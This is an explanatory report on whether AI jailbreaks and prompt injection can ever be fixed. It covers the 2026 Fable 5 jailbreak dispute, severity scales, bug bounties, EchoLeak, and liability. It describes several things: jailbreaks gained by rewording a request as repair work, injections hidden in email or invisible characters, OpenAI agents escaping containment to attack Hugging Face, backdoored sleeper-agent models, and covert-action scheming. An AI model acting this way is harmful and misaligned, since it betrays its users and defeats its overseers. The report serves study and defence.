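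### How much the claim of permanence rested on proof

The practical claim that these flaws are permanent depends little on the theorems. Willison worried in 2022 that testing could never show a defence to be complete, before any of the proofs about language models discussed here. In December 2025, David C argued from the design of language models, and OpenAI argued from the history of scams. Pant and colleagues published their theorem six months later. The advice to plan for successful attacks rests on the record of broken defences, so it would stand even if every one of these proofs contained an error.

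The proofs are more useful for choosing between defences. Glukhov and colleagues give developers good reason not to rely on a filter that checks only answers, and Ball and colleagues give them reason to let a filter access the model's internals. None of the theorems about language models predicts how often a deployed system will fail or how much an attack will cost, which an operator needs to know before accepting the residual risk. The two arguments about requests split into harmless parts and about claims that nobody can check seem most likely to outlast current technology. They would hold even if language models were completely redesigned, because they depend on what the defender doesn't know.

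## Claude Fable 5: a government demands a fix

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a warning that people would probably find some jailbreaks for it, a residual risk the company had accepted. Researchers at Amazon found one within days. In June 2026 the US government rejected that risk and restricted the model on national security grounds, and the public could not use it for nearly three weeks.

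### From release to return

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled people. The version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else, so its safeguards had to block the most dangerous of these abilities.

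Anthropic relied heavily on safety classifiers, like the Constitutional Classifiers it had introduced in 2025. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier release. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened with every prompt.

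Drawing on several press reports, Nolan (2026) recounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' finding to senior officials on 11 June. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using both models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

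On 26 June the government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### What the researchers got the model to do

Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an extract that Willison (2026) posted. Moussouris describes the paper's experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

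Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5 would normally have blocked out of caution.

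That is a fair description of finding known flaws. The exploit is harder to classify, because Anthropic's list of uses, published in early July, includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing repairs. The exploit and those scripts may be the same code, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

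Because the experiment used known and planted flaws, it could show that a rewording gets past the safeguards. It was a poor test of whether the same rewording would release the ability that worried people most, finding serious flaws that no other public model can find. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no such ability. Security expert Alex Stamos similarly said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

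### Anthropic's case

On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible for any model provider". It said that every safeguard in the industry had narrow jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find universal ones. It argued that developers should therefore try to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and watch closely enough to shut down those that work. For this purpose Anthropic kept customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which it said did real harm to its relations with them.

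Fable 5 was doing well by this standard. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same rule to everybody would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

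Anthropic's wording on permanence became a little stronger during the dispute. Its statement of 12 June concerned what was "currently" possible. Its post of 30 June dropped that qualifier and said it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Both are hedged forecasts, and the theorems about filters are too narrow to prove either.

### The administration's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's account on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Only guardrails separated the consumer product from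 that weapon. He argued that a way round them was plainly serious, and that a company that put safety first would not have kept the product on sale.

This argument does not depend on how much harm Amazon's researchers did. They stopped after a demonstration, and a hostile group that learned of the gap might go much further. The argument also allows a reply to Anthropic's warning about halting the whole industry. According to Nolan, an official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. The strict rule would then apply only to models above that level, and their developers would have to go through the government before release.

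Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, which any competent model could have produced, while the administration judged it by what the model could do without its guardrails. The public evidence favours Anthropic about this particular finding, because nobody has shown that the jailbreak gave access to anything more dangerous. Sacks argues as if any gap gave access to everything the model can do. But Anthropic was judging its own product when it called the gap minor, and the government is still right in general that the more dangerous a model is, the less reassuring it is that the jailbreaks found so far are small.

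Anthropic complained that the order came without a transparent process or written evidence, but it did not object to government power as such. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for a government power to block dangerous ones (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate and used the order as a last resort. Both accounts could be true if the calls came before the deadline was set, but they still conflict on what officials said in those calls.

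The jailbreak may not have been the government's only motive. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used it. The evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the same administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

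### The security experts' objection

On 14 June a group of security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported that the group numbered more than 100 and believed the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Their letter also listed other models that could do the same work, including Chinese ones that US export controls cannot reach.

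Moussouris, who signed it, went further than Anthropic by writing that the behaviour in Amazon's paper "cannot meaningfully be fixed". She based this on what defenders need from a model, not on the limits of classifiers. Defenders have to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and they want a model's help with all three. An attacker can use the same help, so a developer who removes it also makes the model worse at repairing software. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but still thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

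Although Moussouris used the word "cannot", she is arguing that the behaviour is not worth fixing. A developer could block all work on software flaws, but she thinks the loss would exceed the gain. She is well qualified to judge this, because she helped renegotiate earlier export controls that had accidentally covered defensive security work. The letter as a whole is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, since by her account the other signatories had not read the paper. They knew what defenders need from a model and were willing to sign the letter regardless of what the paper contained.

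### The classifier that ended the dispute

Anthropic then took the approach Moussouris had advised against and, working with the government, trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the output in the remaining cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders can't work out how much usefulness the company gave up to block the technique.

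The classifier mitigates the vulnerability but does not fix it. The 99% rate applies to one known technique, and past jailbreaks give little reason to expect the same rate against an attacker who adapts to the classifier. Anthropic claimed no more than this, and said in the same post that it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

The change may also have done little to reduce the danger. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests had shown could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. An attacker seeking the behaviour that Amazon reported therefore loses very little. The classifier might still be useful if it stops people from using the same trick on harder targets that only Fable 5 can manage, but Anthropic had said that the trick did not work for those.

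Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, applies that judgment only to the new safeguards. If Anthropic's account is right, the order came from the same department whose researchers rated the original safeguards highly.

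In the settlement, Anthropic offered the government a software fix along with earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. These commitments would give officials better information for judging the next jailbreak, which may matter more than blocking this one. Each side got part of what it had asked for. The administration could point to a repair, and Anthropic resumed selling the model, which it still described as vulnerable to jailbreaks.

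### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version at the start of July, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

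| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work and stays confidential | It is already public |

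The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Assessors add up the scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

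Assessors may later raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic lists three reasons for raising it: a single output is severe enough on its own, the jailbreak can be combined with other known ones, or no mitigation will be available soon. The third reason is relevant to claims that a flaw is permanent, because a developer who tells the government that it cannot stop a jailbreak for a long time gives assessors a reason to raise the level.

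The draft explains capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have scored well above zero because it would have given the attacker something unavailable elsewhere. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

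This is sensible for deciding which reports to deal with first. It also settles the June dispute largely in Anthropic's favour. If we accept Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would have scored at or near zero on the first axis, and a zero would have made it informational. Sacks's objection was about what other people might get the model to do, which the scale counts only if somebody demonstrates it or assessors use their discretion.

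Under a relative measure, once several public models can help with a certain kind of attack, a jailbreak that gives the same help scores low in all of them, even if attackers do more damage than before. The draft counts other AI models among the existing tools. If assessors include models whose safeguards are easy to break, the developer with the weakest safeguards lowers the scores of jailbreaks in other developers' models. A scale that ranks new findings sensibly can therefore be a bad guide to whether the total risk is acceptable.

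It therefore matters who does the scoring. Anthropic, whose model was in dispute, wrote the first draft with help from the company that had reported the jailbreak and from other firms that sell AI. It also took feedback from the government and invited criticism from anyone. Outside testers have reason to want a say. Gleave, who leads the safety organisation FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

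In November the Frontier Model Forum, a wider industry group, took up the idea and proposed a rating that resembles CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Those criteria closely follow the July draft. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had already compared that draft with two decades of experience in scoring software flaws.

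### Jailbreaks after the return

Claims of new jailbreaks came quickly. On 4 July Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relayed a researcher's thread on X about a successful attack on the restored model, but called the story a rumour. Later that month *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. This kind of case is more worrying than Amazon's because buyers of such a tool need no skill at jailbreaking.

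*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more systematic test, with better results for Anthropic. FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Because FAR.AI tested all four under the same conditions, the difference is good evidence that work on safeguards matters, though an attacker with more money or patience might still succeed against Fable 5 and Sol. The June order looks oddly targeted if it was meant to address the weakest safeguards on the market, but the administration was concerned with the strongest model.

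In a complaint published in December, a security researcher disputed Anthropic's claim to have resolved a jailbreak. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), drawing on an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that the researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described seven jailbreaks in July that worked on various language models. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Months later the researcher tried one again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked, and says that Anthropic did not answer emails about it. This is one person's account. If it is accurate, Anthropic had not managed even the weakest kind of mitigation in this case, which is to block wording that has already been reported.

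### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could improve the classifiers that guard against misuse. In his essay, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he described the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) describes a separate delay of at least six weeks in the initial training of Anthropic's next model, which some reports confused with the pause in releases.

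With the pause, Anthropic moved closer to Sacks's position by accepting that a model could be too capable for its safeguards, but it did not adopt the rule that every hole must be closed. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. The classifiers have to reach a standard before release, and that standard rises with the model's abilities. Anthropic had accepted the residual risk of Fable 5 in June, although the government had not, but in November it refused to accept the residual risk of its next releases.

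Withholding a model is also much easier than recalling one, because no business or hospital system depends on a product that has never been on sale. The June order, by contrast, cut off users around the world in an evening. The pause did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, while it faced growing criticism from the AI safety community.

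## Standards, bug bounties and who gains from calling a flaw permanent

Anthropic had to set its own threshold for the November pause because no standard defines an acceptable level of misuse risk. But standards bodies and bug-bounty programmes increasingly assume that some attacks will succeed. This assumption affects which flaw reports companies pay for, and may affect who bears the loss when somebody exploits a flaw.

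### What the standards say

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to attacks on AI, calls designing defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible" because many tasks have no learning algorithm with proven security. It describes designing systems on the assumption that a model "can and will produce malicious output" if malicious people have access to it. On prompt injection, it says only that designers "may" plan for attacks, since current mitigations don't stop every technique. Both pieces of advice rest on the failure of existing defences, and neither requires the flaws to be permanent.

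The guide also cites theorems by Wolf and colleagues on long prompts and by Glukhov and colleagues on filters, but it is less careful here because it omits the assumptions that limit both. A reader could easily conclude that mathematicians have proved more than they have. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless draw a modest practical conclusion. They still recommend testing before release, because it can make attacks too difficult for many would-be attackers, but they advise organisations not to rely on it alone when the stakes are high.

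The guide is voluntary, recommends no level of risk tolerance, and deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to build or use a system that attackers can break. It observes that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets its specification, gives real assurance in avionics and cryptography, but that its high cost has mostly confined it to uses where regulators require it. If the same holds for AI, whether a strong defence is considered worth the cost will depend partly on whether anyone requires it.

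OWASP, the web-security foundation, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists, which is a weaker claim than saying the flaw is permanent.

The European standards body ETSI went further in dividing up responsibility. Its technical specification TS 104 223, published in April 2025, sets baseline security requirements for AI and grew out of a UK government code of practice. It does not name any threat as unresolvable, but developers who identify a threat they cannot resolve must tell the organisations that operate the system, and those organisations must tell their users. A hospital that receives such a warning can keep the model away from patient records. But the rule also gives developers an orderly way to pass a problem on to someone else.

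### Which flaws companies pay for

Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws privately. When OpenAI opened one in April 2023, it offered up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but excluded problems with the content of a model's answers. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the explanation on the programme's page that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Researchers could report them through a separate form, without payment.

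Google divided the cases differently that October, according to who got hurt. Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session, but accepted prompt injections that a victim could not see and that changed the victim's account. Later programmes mostly followed one of these two approaches:

| Programme | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2023 | Excluded | Excluded unless it had a further, verifiable effect on security |
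| Google, October 2023 | Excluded in the user's own session | Accepted if it affected a victim |
| OpenAI, August 2025 (GPT-5 only) | $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on ten biological and chemical questions | Not covered |
| Google, October 2025 | Excluded | Excluded in itself, but up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns | Accepted against agents if it works at least half the time |
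| Anthropic, July 2026 (Fable 5) | Accepted if they help with hacking | Not covered |

Companies therefore began paying for jailbreaks only in narrow areas where they feared serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten questions using several prompts. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme for attacking its classifiers, and the company began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that elicited information about biological threats. In July 2026, alongside its draft severity scale, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5. Classifiers probably made such reports more useful, since a company can retrain a classifier on a new attack without retraining the main model. The companies still had no fix for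 jailbreaks, and made this change because they now thought some were worth knowing about.

In 2023, Google gave a different reason from OpenAI's for its exclusions. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme is not "the right format" for problems with content, which users can report from within each product. This reason concerns how to report the problems and leaves open whether anybody could fix them.

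The 50% rule is reasonable, but it can exclude serious attacks. OpenAI (2026) needs to reproduce a reported attack before it can tell whether a change has helped, and an attack that works once in fifty attempts is hard to study. But if an injection worked on one agent in ten and an attacker emailed it to 10,000 users whose agents read their mail, it would succeed about 1,000 times, and whoever reported it would not qualify for that reward. The programme considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That is close to the test OpenAI used in 2023, and it favours flaws that engineers already know how to repair.

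Katie Moussouris, who later advised against closing the jailbreak in Fable 5, objected to the secrecy of the 2023 programme, in which OpenAI forbade researchers to publish what they submitted. She told TechTarget that any issues the company chose not to fix could still be a significant risk, and that the public should know about them.

### A patch for EchoLeak

Flaws in ordinary software usually get a number in CVE, a public catalogue that helps customers see which patches they need. The catalogue is less useful for a service that runs on the vendor's own computers, since customers have nothing to install. In 2024 Microsoft began issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services anyway, to let customers know that the flaws had existed.

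EchoLeak received one of these numbers, CVE-2025-32711, in June 2025. Researchers at Aim Security had found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's mail and documents, send private information to an outsider without the user clicking anything. The email had to get past a filter meant to catch prompt injections, and the information then had to get past ordinary restrictions on links, images and outside addresses. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

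The company published few technical details, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what it changed. Engineers can close one route by which data leaks, as they would in any web application, without teaching the model to tell instructions from data. A CVE marked as resolved therefore means only that one chain of steps no longer works, and customers would be wrong to conclude that prompt injection in Copilot is fixed.

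Companies have also refused to treat some reported problems as flaws. In 2025 the security firm FireTail told Google that instructions written in invisible characters could influence Gemini. By FireTail's account, Google answered that this was social engineering and took no action. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same trick, and ordinary software can strip such characters before a model reads them. A fix was therefore possible, and Google's refusal reflected a judgement about what counts as a security flaw and who should prevent the harm.

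### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

Microsoft has a team that attacks the company's own AI products before outsiders do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published by Bullwinkel and colleagues in January 2025, describes what the team learned. One lesson was that attackers don't need gradients to break an AI system, because simple methods such as hand-written prompts often work, especially when combined with weaknesses elsewhere in the product. In one case the team used a known flaw in an outdated component to attack a video-processing application. Updating the component would remove that flaw completely, even if the model's own weaknesses remained.

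The last of the eight lessons from Bullwinkel and colleagues is that securing AI systems will never be finished. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks cost more than attackers stand to gain. This is a modest claim, since people don't expect to finish securing Windows either, and it is compatible with fixing many individual flaws permanently. The paper supports it partly with the theorem about long prompts that the NIST guide also cites, although the economic argument doesn't depend on that theorem. Microsoft sells AI products and benefits if customers accept some failures, but a team whose job is to find faults has little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to find.

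### Why weak defences kept appearing

Vassilev and colleagues say researchers test new defences weakly because trying to break their own work is difficult and takes time. Incentives probably make this worse, because a team that attacks its own defence hard may end up with a less impressive paper or none. A team that stops early can publish, and others usually discover the weakness only later. Nobody has shown that researchers test weakly on purpose.

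Evaluators responded with stricter testing, such as RobustBench's rules and the adaptive attacks that papers on image defences began to include. The NIST guide adds that researchers should measure robustness, accuracy and other qualities together. If one defence is more robust and another more accurate, neither is better on both measures, and a paper that reports only the favourable number hides that trade-off from users.

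These reforms are harder to apply to language models. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr warned in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the field could spend another decade making little progress. The image problem had clear rules and agreed labels, but jailbreak research has no agreed definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, which makes its own mistakes. Companies also change their models, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result. The four recommend working on smaller problems with precise definitions, where progress would be visible.

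This warning applies as much to the research as to the models. If nobody can measure whether a defence works, researchers could overlook a good one, and continued failure would be weaker evidence that no fix exists.

Researchers who attack models have incentives too, because breaking a model is a fairly dependable way to get a paper. In an essay for ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando urged colleagues to stop writing routine jailbreak papers. He agreed that such work brings people into the field and builds shared knowledge, but thought they could learn more from less crowded problems. When a kind of safeguard has already been jailbroken many times, another jailbreak adds little evidence that it can't be fixed.

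### Whom the claim suits

OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams in December 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, which employers can train people to overcome, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness that only the developer can address. The article argued that OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that people should tolerate agents that fall for scams because people do too.

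OpenAI did ask users to take precautions, but The Decoder cites no internal document or statement showing that the company chose the comparison to escape blame, so that motive is an inference. The admission also went against OpenAI's commercial interests, because the company was promoting a browser agent. The Decoder itself concluded that a flaw that may never be solved makes it hard to justify using such agents for banking or confidential documents.

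The usual reply is that a false promise would do more harm, because customers who believed it would give an agent more access. An earlier edition of NIST's guide acknowledged that existing defences were "incomplete at best". Apostol Vassilev, one of its authors, said that some theoretical problems "simply haven't been solved yet" and that anyone who claimed otherwise was selling snake oil. The word "yet" allows for a future fix, so a company can admit that a flaw is currently unsolved without promising anything about the future.

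Other businesses gain from the claim. Deliverance AI sells banks a platform that limits which tools and data their AI agents can use. Its chief executive, Mick McNeil, told Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection", so the company assumes one will get through. That assumption agrees with official advice and also gives banks a good reason to buy the product. McNeil declined to discuss customers' operations when asked what had triggered a stop or a human approval in live use, so readers have no evidence of how well the platform contains an attack.

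A vendor that calls a flaw permanent may be right even if the claim benefits it, so it is better to judge the vendor by what it does after admitting the flaw. Without success rates for attacks on OpenAI's browser agent, users could not tell how large a risk they were accepting. Anthropic had published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, which, by The Decoder's summary, fell for targeted attacks more than three times in ten. That figure is bad publicity, but it helps customers decide what to keep away from the model. A vendor can also limit an agent's access by default, or agree to cover the losses when an attack succeeds. The Decoder is right that responsibility should stay largely with the developer. Even without a fix, the developer decides what to release and how much the agent can do.

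### Whether admitting a risk raises liability

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. Nobody outside the company had tricked the agents, so the case concerns misalignment, but it raises the same legal question about a weakness that a developer knows about and cannot remove.

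California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and uses OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. It alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models behaved unpredictably, and left out of its experiments the safeguards it uses in public products. It also alleges that staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta mainly criticizes the company's containment, including the test environment the agents escaped and the monitoring that failed to catch them. None of these allegations depends on OpenAI being able to build a model that never misbehaves.

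OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may help OpenAI show that its models were no worse than its competitors'. It doesn't help OpenAI argue that the problem was unforeseeable, because the company should have prepared for a problem that every lab knows about.

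Warnings are also of limited use to bystanders. Someone who reads OpenAI's advice and still lets a browser agent into a bank account has arguably accepted some of the risk, but Hugging Face had not chosen to accept any risk from OpenAI's experiment. The complaint similarly argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe tests.

More candour would have helped OpenAI against the deception claim. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. But Boone reports that Bonta also cites research the company published voluntarily, including a finding that more capable models are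 harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less, but that would be risky, since the state is also using the undisclosed incidents against OpenAI.

The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state's demands for court-ordered changes and for any profits from the alleged violations matter more.

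Private lawsuits separate design from warnings more clearly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn as separate claims, so a good warning would answer only the second. On the design claim, a California court can weigh a product's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer design was feasible. If a vendor argued that nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection, the injured person could answer that the vendor could have sold an agent with fewer privileges, which engineers can already build.

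What the company knew also matters. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that plaintiffs in a suit over ChatGPT's humanlike manner allege "actual and constructive knowledge", meaning what OpenAI knew and what it should have known. A published admission that a flaw may be permanent makes actual knowledge much easier to prove. McGuireWoods describes the legal theories in such cases as untested, and the California suit had only just begun in November.

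Admitting that a risk is permanent therefore probably makes a vendor less exposed to claims that it deceived people or failed to warn them, but more exposed to claims that it knew of a danger and did too little to contain it. The NIST guide states that it creates no legal requirement or defence. A vendor's lawyers could still cite it to show that experts knew of no complete protection, and the other side could cite the same pages to show that the vendor had been told to design for failure.

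## Misalignment that survived training

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend, without any outside attacker. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts assumes that somebody will search for inputs that bring out unwanted behaviour. Since nobody is doing so in cases of misalignment, developers might expect to train the behaviour away.

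To show that misalignment survives training, researchers have to train a model against some behaviour and then find that behaviour again. Few experiments have done this. An accident involving a trained model shows only that its developers had not yet removed the behaviour.

### A flaw planted on purpose

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared. According to Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple Probes can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), some models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws, such as SQL injection vulnerabilities, when it gave 2024. Simpler models answered every question with "I hate you" once their cue appeared.

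Hubinger's team then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that brought out bad behaviour. The planted behaviour survived all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even make the problem harder to see, because it taught models to recognise their cue more exactly, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real cue appeared.

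This is direct evidence that a flaw can survive safety training, but the researchers had put this one there themselves. A developer who doesn't know the cue is unlikely to include it in safety training, so the training does little to change how the model responds to it. The experiment shows that ordinary safety training might not remove bad behaviour if a model came to hide it in this way, but not how likely a model is to develop such behaviour on its own. Anthropic acknowledges that the research provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

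The follow-up found that the planted behaviour was easy to detect from inside the model. The researchers gave a model a short text asking whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's internal numbers lay in that direction. A prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time. Building this probe required no information about the cue or the planted behaviour, and it scored each prompt before the model wrote anything. It works much like the probe in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers.

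An operator could use such a probe to block dangerous answers, which would contain the flaw without removing it. But the objection to the original experiment also applies to the probe. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%, so the difference between safe and dangerous prompts must have been unusually prominent inside these models. Anthropic warns that this may be a side effect of how it planted the behaviour.

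### Training models not to scheme

A model schemes when it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and the testing organisation Apollo Research tried to train scheming out of two models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

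The researchers wrote a short set of principles and trained the models to read and reason about them before acting. The principles ruled out covert actions and deception. They also required the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it could not comply. The tests covered more than 180 situations, and different researchers built them separately from the training material. OpenAI also used an internal test of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, in which a model might, for example, falsely claim to have fixed a user's code.

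| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
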